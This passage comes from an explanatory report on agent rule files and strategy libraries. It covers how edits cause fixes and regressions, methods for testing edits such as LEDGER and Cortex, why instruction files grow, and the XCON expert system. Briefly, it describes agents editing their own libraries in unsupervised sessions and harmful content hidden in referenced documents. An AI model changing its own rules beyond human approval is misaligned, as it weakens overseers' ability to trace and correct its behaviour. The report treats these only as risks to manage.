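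The new rule requires less than the old one, although most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. A pasta recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but readers could disagree about whether it discourages torture. Much of the new agreement may therefore come from dropping the part that was hard to apply. The retailer could likewise get its supervisors to agree about R2 by adding that a customer's history is never a reason to concede, but it would first have to decide whether it wants that policy.

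### What reviewers find in real rule files

The three refund rules are short, and each one concerns a decision that somebody might want to forecast. Real rule files contain much else. Jiang and Nam (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied the rule files that 401 open-source projects had written for Cursor, an AI code editor, and sorted their lines by content:

| Content | Share of lines |
|---|---|
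| Facts about the project, such as its structure and tools | 35% |
| General guidelines, such as "Cache expensive operations" | 33% |
| Conventions for code and files | 15% |
| Examples | 9% |
| Instructions on how the model should work or respond | 8% |

A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed reasonably well with the two researchers on a sample. The figure for examples is too low because it excludes blocks of code.

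Most of these lines would do little to help people predict what an agent will do. A list of folders doesn't show what the agent will do with them, and a skilled programmer would follow many of the guidelines anyway. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,310 rules from 83 projects with a survey of 99 practitioners and found a similar mismatch. The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the files mostly covered workflow and formatting.

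A reviewer also can't assume that someone on the project thought about every line. Jiang and Nam found that 28.7% of lines were exact duplicates, which developers had often copied from other projects, shared templates or tool documentation. Copying can be sensible, since a tool's makers probably know how an agent should use it. But in some projects, more than 96% of the lines were duplicates. One rule file included the start of a chatbot's reply, "Okay, I can help you summarize this pattern", which suggests nobody had read the text closely before adding it.

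*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) used automatic checks to look for six kinds of defect in the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files of 100 popular projects, and found at least one in 91 of the 100. The files are better than that figure suggests, because the most common defect was repeating style rules that other software already enforces, which wastes space but needn't mislead anyone. The study also didn't test whether any of the defects changed what agents did.

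Conflicting instructions are more serious for someone trying to forecast. A language model flagged them in 28 files, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 by hand. One of these files contained an instruction to put new components in one folder and, further down, an instruction to put them in a different one. The true number may be higher, because the researcher checked only the flagged files. Since 12 of the 28 were false alarms, the model is useful for choosing which files a person should check, but a person still has to check them.

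The researcher confirmed blind references in 14 files. These references point to another document without explaining what it contains or when to read it. One file, for example, referred the agent to a document for details of a planned plugin system. A reviewer who reads only the rule file doesn't know what instructions that document contains or whether the agent will open it. Somebody could also rewrite the document without changing the file the reviewer approved. Harmful content can be hidden in the text of a third-party entry or in a document it refers to, so a reviewer has to check each entry's source as well as its text.

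## What an edit changes, intended and unintended

Someone who finds a fault in a library can usually correct the text within a minute, and advocates count this among the main attractions of readable libraries. It is harder to know whether the agent's behavior has improved. An edited rule can affect every case where the agent applies it, including cases the agent already handled well.

### Four outcomes for every case

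Suppose the retailer's staff notice that R3 leads the agent to pay some false claims. They change its ending from "refund at once" to "refund at once if they send a photograph of the damage". They then run the agent on 1,000 past claims with known correct decisions, once with each wording.

Badhe and Tiwari sort the results of such a comparison into four groups: fix, preserve, regress and miss. For the new R3, the counts might be:

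| | Right with the new R3 | Wrong with the new R3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the old R3** | Preserve: 780 | Regress: 20 |
| **Wrong with the old R3** | Fix: 30 | Miss: 170 |

Only the fixes and regressions affect accuracy:

change in accuracy = (fixes − regressions) / cases = (30 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.01

Accuracy rises from 80% to 81%. It would rise by the same amount with 10 fixes and no regressions or with 200 fixes and 190 regressions, but in the second case the agent would treat 390 customers differently.

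A reader can't see the 20 regressions in the new wording. They might be claims from customers whose parcels never arrived and who so have no damage to photograph. A careful reader might think of such customers, but couldn't tell from the text how many there are or how the agent will treat them. Accuracy also counts every case equally, however much money is involved. If each fix stops a $60 false claim and each regression denies an honest customer $340, the edit saves $1,800 and wrongly withholds $6,800.

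Even the one-point gain could be luck. If the edit were equally likely to fix or break each of the 50 claims that changed, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would occur about 20% of the time. Some of the 50 would probably have changed without the edit, because the agent's answers vary from run to run. The staff can estimate how many by running the old wording twice.

### Rules that overturn correct decisions

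Badhe and Tiwari developed this accounting for LEDGER, a method for improving models that classify text under a written policy. LEDGER leaves the official policy and the classifier unchanged. A second model writes a short playbook to correct the mistakes the classifier makes when it has only the policy.

If such a playbook is based only on the model's mistakes, its rules may also match cases that the model was getting right, because the two kinds of case often share keywords. Badhe and Tiwari call this the rule-overlap trap. They demonstrated it on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that the model must label as hateful, offensive or normal. Ten rules based only on mistakes corrected the labels of 89 of 500 test posts but made 96 correct labels wrong, so accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.8%.

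On a second collection of posts, SBIC, the same approach raised overall accuracy from 73.1% to 77.4%, but the model became much worse at recognising posts that were offensive without being hateful. Among 27 non-hateful posts that mentioned certain minority groups, the number it wrongly labelled hateful rose from 2 to 12.

LEDGER addresses this problem by putting exceptions first within each section of the playbook and giving every rule a "do not apply when" limit. In a playbook for consumer contracts, for example, one early exception treats a clause as lawful if it lets users close their own accounts. The exception doesn't apply if the clause also caps the company's liability or lets the company end the contract on its own. LEDGER also tests the rules on cases the model already gets right.

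The retailer could put a similar exception ahead of R3: "If the parcel never arrived, check the courier's record instead of asking for a photograph. Do not apply this when the courier has the customer's signature." That might fix some of the 20 broken cases, but the retailer would need another test to find out whether it breaks others.

With these changes, LEDGER improved its main score, macro-F1, on all three of its benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for each category, with every category counting equally. A category's score combines the share of its cases that the model finds and the share of the model's assignments to it that are correct.

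| Benchmark | Macro-F1 | Fixes | Regressions | Subgroup false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, 500 posts | 58.9 → 68.4 | 79 | 37 | 40.9% → 16.8% |
| SBIC, 350 posts | 69.5 → 73.7 | 49 | 25 | 7.4% → 18.5% |
| Unfair-ToS, 350 contract clauses | 74.9 → 86.0 | 46 | 9 | 19.2% → 9.8% |

The subgroups are posts that mention particular minorities or, for the contracts, clauses on particular topics such as liability. Macro-F1 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points, and subgroup false positives fell by up to 24.1 points. On SBIC, however, false positives rose from 2 to 5 of the 27 posts. The sample is tiny, but a version of LEDGER with no allowance for extra false positives still produced 4. It also scored 69.0 on macro-F1, slightly below the policy alone.

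It isn't clear how much of LEDGER's result comes from putting exceptions first. In another comparison, a model rewrote the whole HateXplain playbook over three rounds while seeing examples of correct decisions. The rewritten playbook corrected decisions on 68 posts and introduced errors on 27, for a macro-F1 of 67.1, close to LEDGER's. Checking the cases that were already right may prevent much of the damage, whatever the order of the rules. LEDGER did have fewer subgroup false positives, at 16.8% against 27.7%. Its order is only a written instruction, and no program makes the model check the exceptions first.

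LEDGER also keeps the four counts for each rule, although these depend on the model's own report of which rules it used. In the HateXplain training data, the model cited a rule against dehumanising language in 67 cases and was right in 49 of them. But the rule had no fixes and no regressions, so the model would have been right in the same 49 cases without the playbook. A reviewer who knew only that the rule was "73% accurate" might credit it with all 49.

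### Similar revisions, opposite results

A study of a related problem gives some reason to doubt that reviewers who can't see an edit's side effects in its wording can still recognise the kinds of change that tend to help. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write and revise a harness, the program that manages a model's memory, tools and calls, to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The model received the records of five development games and revised its harness, then repeated the process once. Lehmann and Vahdati tested every version on 20 other games, scoring it from 0 to 100 for how efficiently it completed levels compared with people.

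Each revision also received a label for what it did to the harness's strategy. Three harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting received the same labels, with the first revision reorienting the strategy and the second extending it. Yet one harness's score rose from 20.4 to 53.6, another's fell from 27.9 to 12.7, and the third's fell by almost 11 points. Luck is unlikely to explain the large gain, because ten runs of the improved harness averaged 48.5 and none scored below 43.

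Closer reading didn't reliably identify the good revisions either, although someone who read the code would learn much more than they would from a coarse label like "reoriented". GPT-5.6 Sol examined all 54 revisions in detail without knowing the results. It found that in every case the revising model had inspected evidence from its games, addressed a problem the evidence supported, and produced a program that ran. But only 15 of the 27 final harnesses scored higher than their first versions on the 20 games, and the other 12 scored lower.

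The models were changing a program, typically by hundreds of lines, while the retailer's staff are changing one sentence, so the size of the swings shows little about R3. The lesson about evidence applies more widely, because a reviewer would probably approve an edit to R3 for the same reasons, that it responds to real mistakes and makes sense.

Testing an edit on the cases that prompted it can also mislead. The average harness improved by 8.4 points on the five development games but by only 2.8 on the other 20, a gain small enough to be chance. The retailer should therefore set aside some claims for testing that nobody uses when writing edits.

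A revision process should also keep the old version when no edit improves on it. The models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study could do this but never did. If Lehmann and Vahdati had used whichever version scored best on the development games, the number of harnesses that got worse would have fallen from 12 to 5. They thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

### Accepting an edit only after a test

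Giampieri's tool, Cortex, keeps the old library unless a new entry proves itself. It looks for a problem that recurs, such as a correction the developer has made at least three times, and writes one rule or skill to prevent it. The coding agent first attempts the relevant failing tasks with and without the new entry. If the entry seems to help, the agent attempts every saved task three times each way. A program accepts the entry only if it meets all of these conditions:

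- At least one task improves, and the agent gains at least two more successful runs than it loses.
- No task loses more than one of its three runs.
- Tasks that the agent always passed lose none.
- The agent receives the rule, or opens the skill, in at least one run.

The last condition stops Cortex from crediting text that the agent never used. If an entry fails only the second or third condition, Cortex repeats the affected tasks before rejecting it.

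One rejected rule concerned how code in a small shop application should read the current time. The rule turned more runs from failures into passes than the reverse, but the agent failed a task it had always passed, and failed it again when Cortex repeated it. The rule applied to the whole shop folder. Cortex accepted a replacement that applies to only three files. Limiting where a rule loads is another way to stop it from affecting cases the agent already handled correctly.

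Conditions this strict will also reject some good edits. Suppose the agent passes each of ten tasks 90% of the time, whatever the library contains. A new entry that helps on other tasks would still fail the third condition on the same task twice in a row about a third of the time.

Giampieri tested the acceptance process with 29 entries whose value was known in advance. Twenty were placebos (plausible advice unrelated to the project's conventions), five were harmful, and four were good. Cortex accepted none of the placebos or harmful entries, but it accepted only two of the four good ones.

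Giampieri acknowledges that this was a weak test. The agent never opened the placebos, which were all skills, or the two harmful skills, so Cortex had no effect to judge. The three harmful rules did reach the agent, but mostly on tasks it already failed. Cortex reached no verdict on them, even though one made the agent fail a task it could otherwise pass. The results show that Cortex doesn't keep unused text, but not that it can detect harmful text.

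The libraries that Cortex built provide better evidence about side effects. In four separate runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned conventions such as the one about reading the time, and its success rate on new tasks involving those conventions rose by an average of 55 percentage points. Its success rate on ordinary bugs, which it had always fixed without help, fell by 0.8 points. The library could only have lowered that rate, so such a small drop is encouraging, although the result comes from a small artificial project.

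### Gains that later edits undo

A good edit can also lose its effect after further edits. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared ACE with several modified versions of it, following 57 AppWorld tasks through 30 rounds of edits to a playbook. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the edits and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite attempted the tasks.

With every method, the agent solved each of the 57 tasks at some point, but it never solved more than 53 with the same playbook. Even with the steadiest method, the agent was failing an average of about seven tasks that it had solved within the previous five rounds. It later recovered 76–96% of the tasks it had lost, depending on the method.

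Vassilyev and colleagues describe these losses as forgetting, but some must be ordinary variation. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, two attempts will have different results in 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even without an edit. This variation may also partly explain the high recovery rates.

A long series of edits can also make an agent perform worse overall. On RewardBench 2, where a model judges which response to a prompt is best, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 67.2% with its original playbook and 62.7% after 30 rounds of ACE's edits. Vassilyev and colleagues suggest that step-by-step rules, each meant to prevent a particular failure, interfered with the model's overall judgement. The score reached 77.8% when the editing model could compare successful and failed attempts at the same question.

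Keeping a record of past edits also helped. In one version, the editing model received a running log of what it had changed, why, and which entries seemed to work. This version beat ACE in five of eight comparisons, and Vassilyev and colleagues think the log stopped the model from undoing useful edits. A retailer with several people editing its rules has the same problem. To speed up refunds, someone who doesn't know why R3 requires a photograph may remove that requirement, and the false claims will return.

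### The same library under another model

An agent's behavior can change even if nobody edits the library, because a new model may interpret the same rules differently or open different skills.

Badhe and Tiwari measured the effect of changing the model by giving the same ten-rule HateXplain playbook to three models. LEDGER had developed it for the first of these and never consulted the other two. The false positives in the table are the number of posts wrongly labelled hateful, out of 137 non-hateful posts that mentioned a tracked group:

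| Model | False positives without the playbook | False positives with it | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56 | 23 | +9.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67 | 46 | +6.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 36 | +15.0 |

The playbook helped every model, which supports the claim that written rules can transfer between models. But with the same rules, Gemma wrongly labelled twice as many of these posts hateful as Gemini did. Someone who had approved the playbook after testing it on Gemini would have expected too few of these errors from Gemma.

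None of these models is an upgrade of another, so the table doesn't directly measure the effect of upgrading. Giampieri's comparison of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 comes closer. Sonnet gained far less from the same library, and when Cortex retested the library's four entries with Sonnet, it found that two could be removed without measurable loss.

A rule that corrected the old model could also push a new one too far. Suppose the staff wrote R2 because the old model gave in to upset customers too easily. A new model that is already firm might follow R2 by refusing upset customers with valid claims. The change log would not show this problem, because R2's wording would be the same.

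The retailer can check whether the rules still help by running the same claims with the old and new models, each with and without the library. Testing the new model only with the library wouldn't show this. Whenever the model changes, Cortex's maintenance command plans a new test of every entry that its saved tasks can measure.

### What editing does better than retraining

Vassilyev and colleagues note that retraining is expensive, hard to do continuously and liable to make a model forget what it learned before. Their results suggest that editing text doesn't remove the risk of forgetting, but editing still has advantages.

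Editing a strategy library is quick and can work with little data. LEDGER used 480 labelled posts to write its HateXplain playbook and another 200 to choose between versions. It scored 68.4, similar to the 67.4–68.7 that earlier researchers got by training BERT, an older language model, on about 15,000 posts. The comparison is rough because the BERT models were tested on a larger set of posts. Testing an edit properly takes longer than writing it. With 26 saved tasks, Cortex's full test of one entry requires 156 runs.

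Text also makes it easier to find and reverse a particular change. A version-control system such as Git records which words changed, when, and under whose account. If refunds go wrong after an edit to R3, the retailer can ask whoever made the edit what they intended, and restore the old sentence without losing other improvements. A developer can also restore old model weights, but that undoes everything the training changed. Comparing two sets of weights doesn't produce a list of changed rules that a manager can read.

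The name recorded with an edit is useful only if that person made or approved the decision. When an agent edits its own library, the log may trace the change to a session that nobody supervised. A retailer that wants someone to be accountable for each change can require a person to approve it. The approver will need test results as well as the new wording, because the wording alone can show only that the edit looks reasonable.

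Reversing an edit doesn't undo everything that followed from it. The retailer may not recover refunds the agent has already paid. If the agent wrote R4 from conversations in which it followed a faulty R3, R4 will remain in the library after the staff correct R3, and the agent may keep paying the same claims. The staff therefore need to check the entries the agent added while the faulty rule was in use, or restore the whole library to an earlier version.

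## Why libraries grow, and what growth does to review

Staff who correct R3 also have to find R4 and anything else the agent learned while R3 was wrong. That is quick in a library of four entries, but libraries tend to grow. In longer libraries, agents pick the wrong entry more often and break more of the rules they receive, and people have more trouble spotting duplicates and conflicts.

### How much instruction files grow

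*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracks 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public GitHub repositories, each with a CLAUDE.md, an AGENTS.md or the equivalent file for GitHub Copilot. A program split every version of a file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, to tell deleted instructions from reworded ones. In a hand-checked sample, the program found 93% of the true matches and made no false ones.

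The number of instructions in the files more than tripled on average, peaking at 226% above the first version. Outside mass rewrites, the files gained a net 4.7 instructions per commit (a saved set of changes). Individual instructions hardly got longer.

The average overstates how much the typical file grows. A file that goes from 2 instructions to 40 has grown by 1,900%, and a few such files raise the mean a lot. The median file grew by only 19%, and about 27% of the repositories with more than one version lost instructions. The median file still ended with 39 instructions, and a tenth of files ended with about 131 or more. Cai and colleagues also cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which most rule files for the Cursor editor never changed after they were added. Unlimited growth is therefore a problem in files that people actively maintain.

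People mostly add rules in response to mistakes. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 77.78% of developers said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. The practitioner's guide *Audit your Agent files* (Osmani, 2026) describes the same habit, and Osmani admits to it.

Many of these changes seem to help. When Cai and colleagues checked 160 rule changes, the share of project files and other output that complied with the rule rose from 49% before the change to 72% after it. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from developers fixing the code by hand after writing a rule. Still, a retailer that adds a rule after each bad refund is acting sensibly, and the trouble comes from the rules it never removes.

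### Rewrites and regrowth

Maintainers rarely remove instructions one by one. Chakrabarti found that 67.2% of instruction removals happened in wholesale rewrites, defined as commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12. Nearly a third of the rewrites left the file empty.

The files then grew again. In 52 files with at least ten commits on either side of their first rewrite, the median length fell by 73.1% and was still 60.7% below its old level ten commits later. Chakrabarti reports faster percentage growth after the rewrite, at 4.8% per commit against 2.8% before, but the files were much shorter by then. For a file with 100 instructions just before its rewrite, the medians imply a rise from about 79 to 100 beforehand, a cut to 27, and a rise to 39 afterwards. The file therefore gained about 21 instructions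 before the rewrite and 12 after it.

Some of the growth after a rewrite restores rules that the rewrite removed. These restored rules made up 60% of the new instructions that repeated something the file had once contained. Maintainers had apparently cut rules they still needed, although the measurement relies on similarity of wording.

The repositories don't show the outcome described in the paper's abstract, where files grow until agents become "non-functional". Maintainers mentioned length or a need for trimming in 5% of the 1,018 descriptions they attached to rewrites, and they did not say in any of them that the file had stopped working.

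### Why old rules stay

Chakrabarti attributes the growth to maintainers forgetting why rules were written. They need the reason for a rule to delete it safely, and it usually isn't in the file. Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". A maintainer may remember the reason for a while, but after forgetting it, leaves the rule alone in case it matters.

The model measures a rule's age, a, in commits since somebody added it. The chance that a maintainer can still recover the reason is

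e^(−ba)

where b is the rate of forgetting. The maintainer deletes the rule only if the reason is recoverable and the rule turns out to be unnecessary, which has probability s. The chance of deletion at age a, for a rule that has lasted that long, is therefore

h(a) = s · e^(−ba)

A rule survives to age a if it escapes deletion at every commit up to then:

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

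Across the repositories, the fitted values were b = 0.222 and s = 0.072. The chance of recovering a reason halves every ln 2/0.222, or 3.1, commits. These values give the following:

| Age in commits | Reason still recoverable | Chance of deletion at that commit | Rules still in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 51% | 3.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1% | 75% |

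The last column stops falling at 74.5%. This limit is S∞, the share of rules that nobody ever deletes individually. If maintainers add A rules per commit, then after t commits the expected size of the file is approximately

A · S∞ · t

plus a small, roughly constant number of recent rules that somebody will still delete. With five additions per commit, 5 × 0.745, or about 3.7, become permanent each time. After 100 commits the file has more than 370 rules, and nothing in the model slows it down.

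The growth is unlimited because maintainers become less likely to delete a rule as it ages. If they instead deleted 3% of rules at every commit, regardless of age, a rule would last about 33 commits on average, and a file that gained five rules per commit would level off at around 167 rules.

The 74.5% figure leaves out wholesale rewrites, which remove most of the rules that disappear, so it describes only what would happen to a file that nobody ever rewrote. It is also extrapolated from a curve fitted to mostly short histories.

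### Is forgetting the cause?

The forgetting curve is an interpretation, because the data record deletions, not what maintainers remember. Two other explanations fit the data badly. If old rules mainly went out of date, deletion should become more likely as a rule ages, but it becomes less likely. If maintainers were spreading a fixed effort over a longer file, deletion should depend on the file's length, not the rule's age. Length had some effect, but age still mattered after Chakrabarti controlled for length.

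Maintainers may quickly remove the rules that don't work, so that the old ones left in the file are mostly good. This possibility is harder to exclude. A model of such early removal fitted much worse than the forgetting model in the main analysis, but the two were fairly close under a second estimation method, with R² values of 0.54 and 0.66. At its fitted values, the early-removal model also predicts growth without limit, although no fixed share of its rules is permanent. The evidence for continued growth is therefore stronger than the evidence that forgetting causes it.

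The person who wrote an instruction was 1.33 times as likely to delete it as other contributors were, which does support forgetting as an explanation. Authors presumably remember their own reasons better, but they may also feel freer to delete their own work than a colleague's.

### What it costs to check a rule

A maintainer who doesn't know the reason for a rule can still test what happens when it is removed. Chakrabarti argues that a full audit by removal needs a number of tests proportional to 2^|D|, where |D| is the number of rules, because several rules may have the same effect, as R3 and R4 did.

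The cost depends on which rules might interact. For the median file of 39 rules, with ten runs for each version of the library, it would be:

| Assumption | Versions to test | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule acts alone | 40 | 400 |
| Rules also interact in pairs | 781 | 7,810 |
| Any combination may matter | about 5.5 × 10¹¹ | about 5.5 × 10¹² |

The middle row covers the full library, the 39 single removals, and the 39 × 38/2 = 741 pairs. The bottom row is 2³⁹, the number of subsets of 39 rules.

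The bottom row is a worst case, which applies only if some large combination of rules could have an effect that no smaller test reveals. Most rules in a real file have little to do with one another. A greeting rule, for example, is unlikely to change what R1 does. If the 39 rules fell into 13 groups of three and interacted only within their groups, testing 92 versions would be enough. But somebody has to choose the groups, and if they separate rules that interact, the tests would miss that interaction.

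Another method that needs few comparisons is to remove entries one after another, leaving out each one whose removal changes nothing. Suppose R1 and a later entry, R5, both make the agent ask a supervisor about large refunds. If the retailer tested each one separately against the full library, both would seem unnecessary. If it instead removes R1, sees no change and leaves it out, the unauthorised refunds appear when it removes R5, so it puts R5 back. One pass through the library takes 39 comparisons.

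The result of this method depends on the order in which the retailer tests the rules, and here the retailer would lose R1's exact figure and keep a vaguer rule. Errors also accumulate. If the agent needs 30 of the 39 rules, and each test has a 5% chance of missing a needed rule's effect, the retailer will wrongly delete 1.5 rules on average.

In a later experiment, Chakrabarti tested 300 instructions from a benchmark by removing them one at a time. About 17% had no measurable effect when removed alone. Removing all of those together reduced the share of requirements the model met only from 85.6% to 85.4%. Interactions between instructions seem to have mattered little there, but each task had only two or three instructions, which left few opportunities for overlap.

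Growth also makes review harder, even for someone who runs no tests. A reviewer who approves five new rules a day has more possible conflicts to consider as the file grows, because each new rule could conflict with any other rule, new or old. Adding five rules to a file of 39 creates 205 new pairs to consider, and adding five to a file of 131 creates 665. A reviewer who reads only the day's changes won't check most of these.

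### Writing down the reason

Chakrabarti proposes a remedy from ordinary programming, where developers leave comments in code for whoever changes it next. A comment on a rule records why the rule exists. The system removes the comments before the agent receives the file, as Claude Code already does with certain comments in CLAUDE.md.

Chakrabarti tested this idea on IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a set number of sentences. The requirements were hidden, and one model, the maintainer, tried to rediscover them by editing the instructions of another model, the writer. In each round the writer attempted the task and a program checked two of the hidden requirements. The maintainer received only vague complaints, such as that the response had the wrong number of sentences, and could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a fresh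 maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds, so any reasons for existing instructions had to be in the file.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, the results were:

| | Instructions at the end | Excess over the original number | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| Comments | 2.2 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

Comments removed nearly all the excess without lowering the writer's performance, which was poor either way. The writer met 85.6% of the requirements with the benchmark's original instructions and about 22% with no instructions. The commented files had the right number of instructions on average, but evidently not the right ones. The agent missed more than half of what its users wanted, and a compliance officer looking at its short, fully commented library would have no reason to suspect this.

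In shorter runs of 15 rounds, Chakrabarti gave some maintainers comments taken from unrelated tasks. These maintainers kept their files just as short, but the share of requirements the writer met was 5.1 points lower. It seems that almost any comments can encourage a model to prune, while relevant ones help it choose what to keep. Replacing a fixed set of fields with free-form notes eliminated almost all of the reduction in size, although that comparison comes from a single set of runs.

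The fields included the failure that prompted the rule, the maintainer's hypothesis, what would refute it, and what earlier maintainers had ruled out. For the photograph requirement in R3, a comment might read: "Added in May after the agent paid 12 false damage claims. Telling it to check claims carefully had not helped. Remove if the warehouse starts inspecting every return before payment." Someone who wants faster refunds can see why the requirement exists and when it would be safe to drop it.

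Comments may be more useful with stronger models. Without comments, the file grew to 6.7 times its original number of instructions when Claude Opus 5 maintained it, and to 1.7 times when Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Comments reduced the excess with both models, and with Opus 5 they also raised the share of requirements met by 8.3 percentage points.

The evidence from real projects is thinner. Chakrabarti took 11 instruction files as they stood just before a wholesale rewrite and had a model reconstruct a comment for each instruction from the project's history. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned each file with or without the comments. The writer attempted 37 tasks from the same projects, and two other models judged how well its work followed the instructions that had survived the real rewrite:

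| File | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is the bottom row's gain over the projects' own rewrites. The gain over leaving the file alone is only 2.1 points. The shortest file scored lowest, even though the judges were marking the instructions it contained, which suggests that shorter files are not always easier to follow. The judges often disagreed about which instructions applied.

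A comment can also be wrong. The agent's own comment on R3 would have repeated its doubtful inference from grateful customers, and a reviewer would still need the provenance record to see how little evidence supported it. Comments also need maintenance. If the warehouse starts inspecting returns and nobody tells whoever maintains R3, the photograph requirement will stay.

### Pruning on a schedule

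Practitioners who haven't recorded why they added each instruction usually prune on a regular schedule. Osmani runs Claude's /doctor command every few weeks, reviews the agent's memory separately, and asks whether each instruction is still worth keeping. Even so, some of Osmani's files have exceeded Anthropic's 200-line target. The guide also relays more drastic advice, to delete CLAUDE.md, skills and hooks every couple of months and rebuild only what matters.

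There are good reasons to rebuild a library from scratch. New models need fewer corrections. Cortex found that two of four entries could be removed once Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5. In a rebuild, the maintainer also adds rules in response to failures instead of trying to prove that old ones are unnecessary. Osmani reports that people are afraid to try this because quality might drop and they have no easy way to restore the old setup. Version control can restore the text, but maintainers would still have to notice when to restore it.

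Deleting everything and waiting for failures works for rules whose absence soon shows. If the agent forgets a coding convention, the next review will probably catch it. R1 is different. Suppose that without R1 the agent makes one extra unauthorised refund in every 100 claims above $200, and that the retailer handles 20 such claims during a trial. The chance that the trial includes no extra refund is

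0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so the retailer would probably conclude that it didn't need R1. Deleting hooks in the same way is riskier still, because a hook may be the only enforced check on payments.

Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. The retailer could require a named manager's approval to remove R1 and prune the rules on tone and formatting freely. But if staff mark every rule as safety-relevant, automatic pruning will remove nothing and the library will keep growing as before.

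### XCON

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had this problem in the 1980s with XCON, an expert system (a program that applies hand-written if-then rules to specialist work). XCON checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and worked out how to fit the components into cabinets. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from the mid-1980s, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon University in 1980, about 1,000 when DEC's staff took over its maintenance, and later 2,500.

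By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). About half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC created a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

Much of the difficulty was the one Chakrabarti describes. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) draw on Soloway and colleagues to explain that large rule bases are hard to modify because nobody has clearly specified what each rule is for. Programmers also struggle to know where to add something without disturbing the rest. XCON's satisfactory performance is a warning against judging a library by its agent's results, because a system can work well long after people can no longer change it safely.

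Maintenance was also expensive, and Polit thought it was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. A strategy library needs no special language, so a refund manager can edit R3 without training. That makes changes cheaper, but it also lets more people add rules without knowing what the existing ones are for.

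The parallel is weaker on the cause of growth. XCON needed new rules because DEC kept selling new equipment, so it would have been very large even with only the rules it needed. Wright (1993) cites a company estimate that 40–50% of its product knowledge changed each year. XCON's maintainers constantly revised old rules, whereas maintainers of the GitHub files mostly left old rules alone.

XCON's rules were also program code. Yen and colleagues complain that maintainers of such systems could not easily predict which of several matching rules would run, but once a rule was chosen, the program carried it out as written. The retailer's agent may load R2 and still not follow it. However, a language model can do much of its work without rules. DEC had to write down all the knowledge XCON used to fit parts into a cabinet, while the refund agent can already read a complaint and write a polite reply.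 The retailer can therefore aim for a far smaller library than DEC could, limited to its own policies and the mistakes its agent actually makes.
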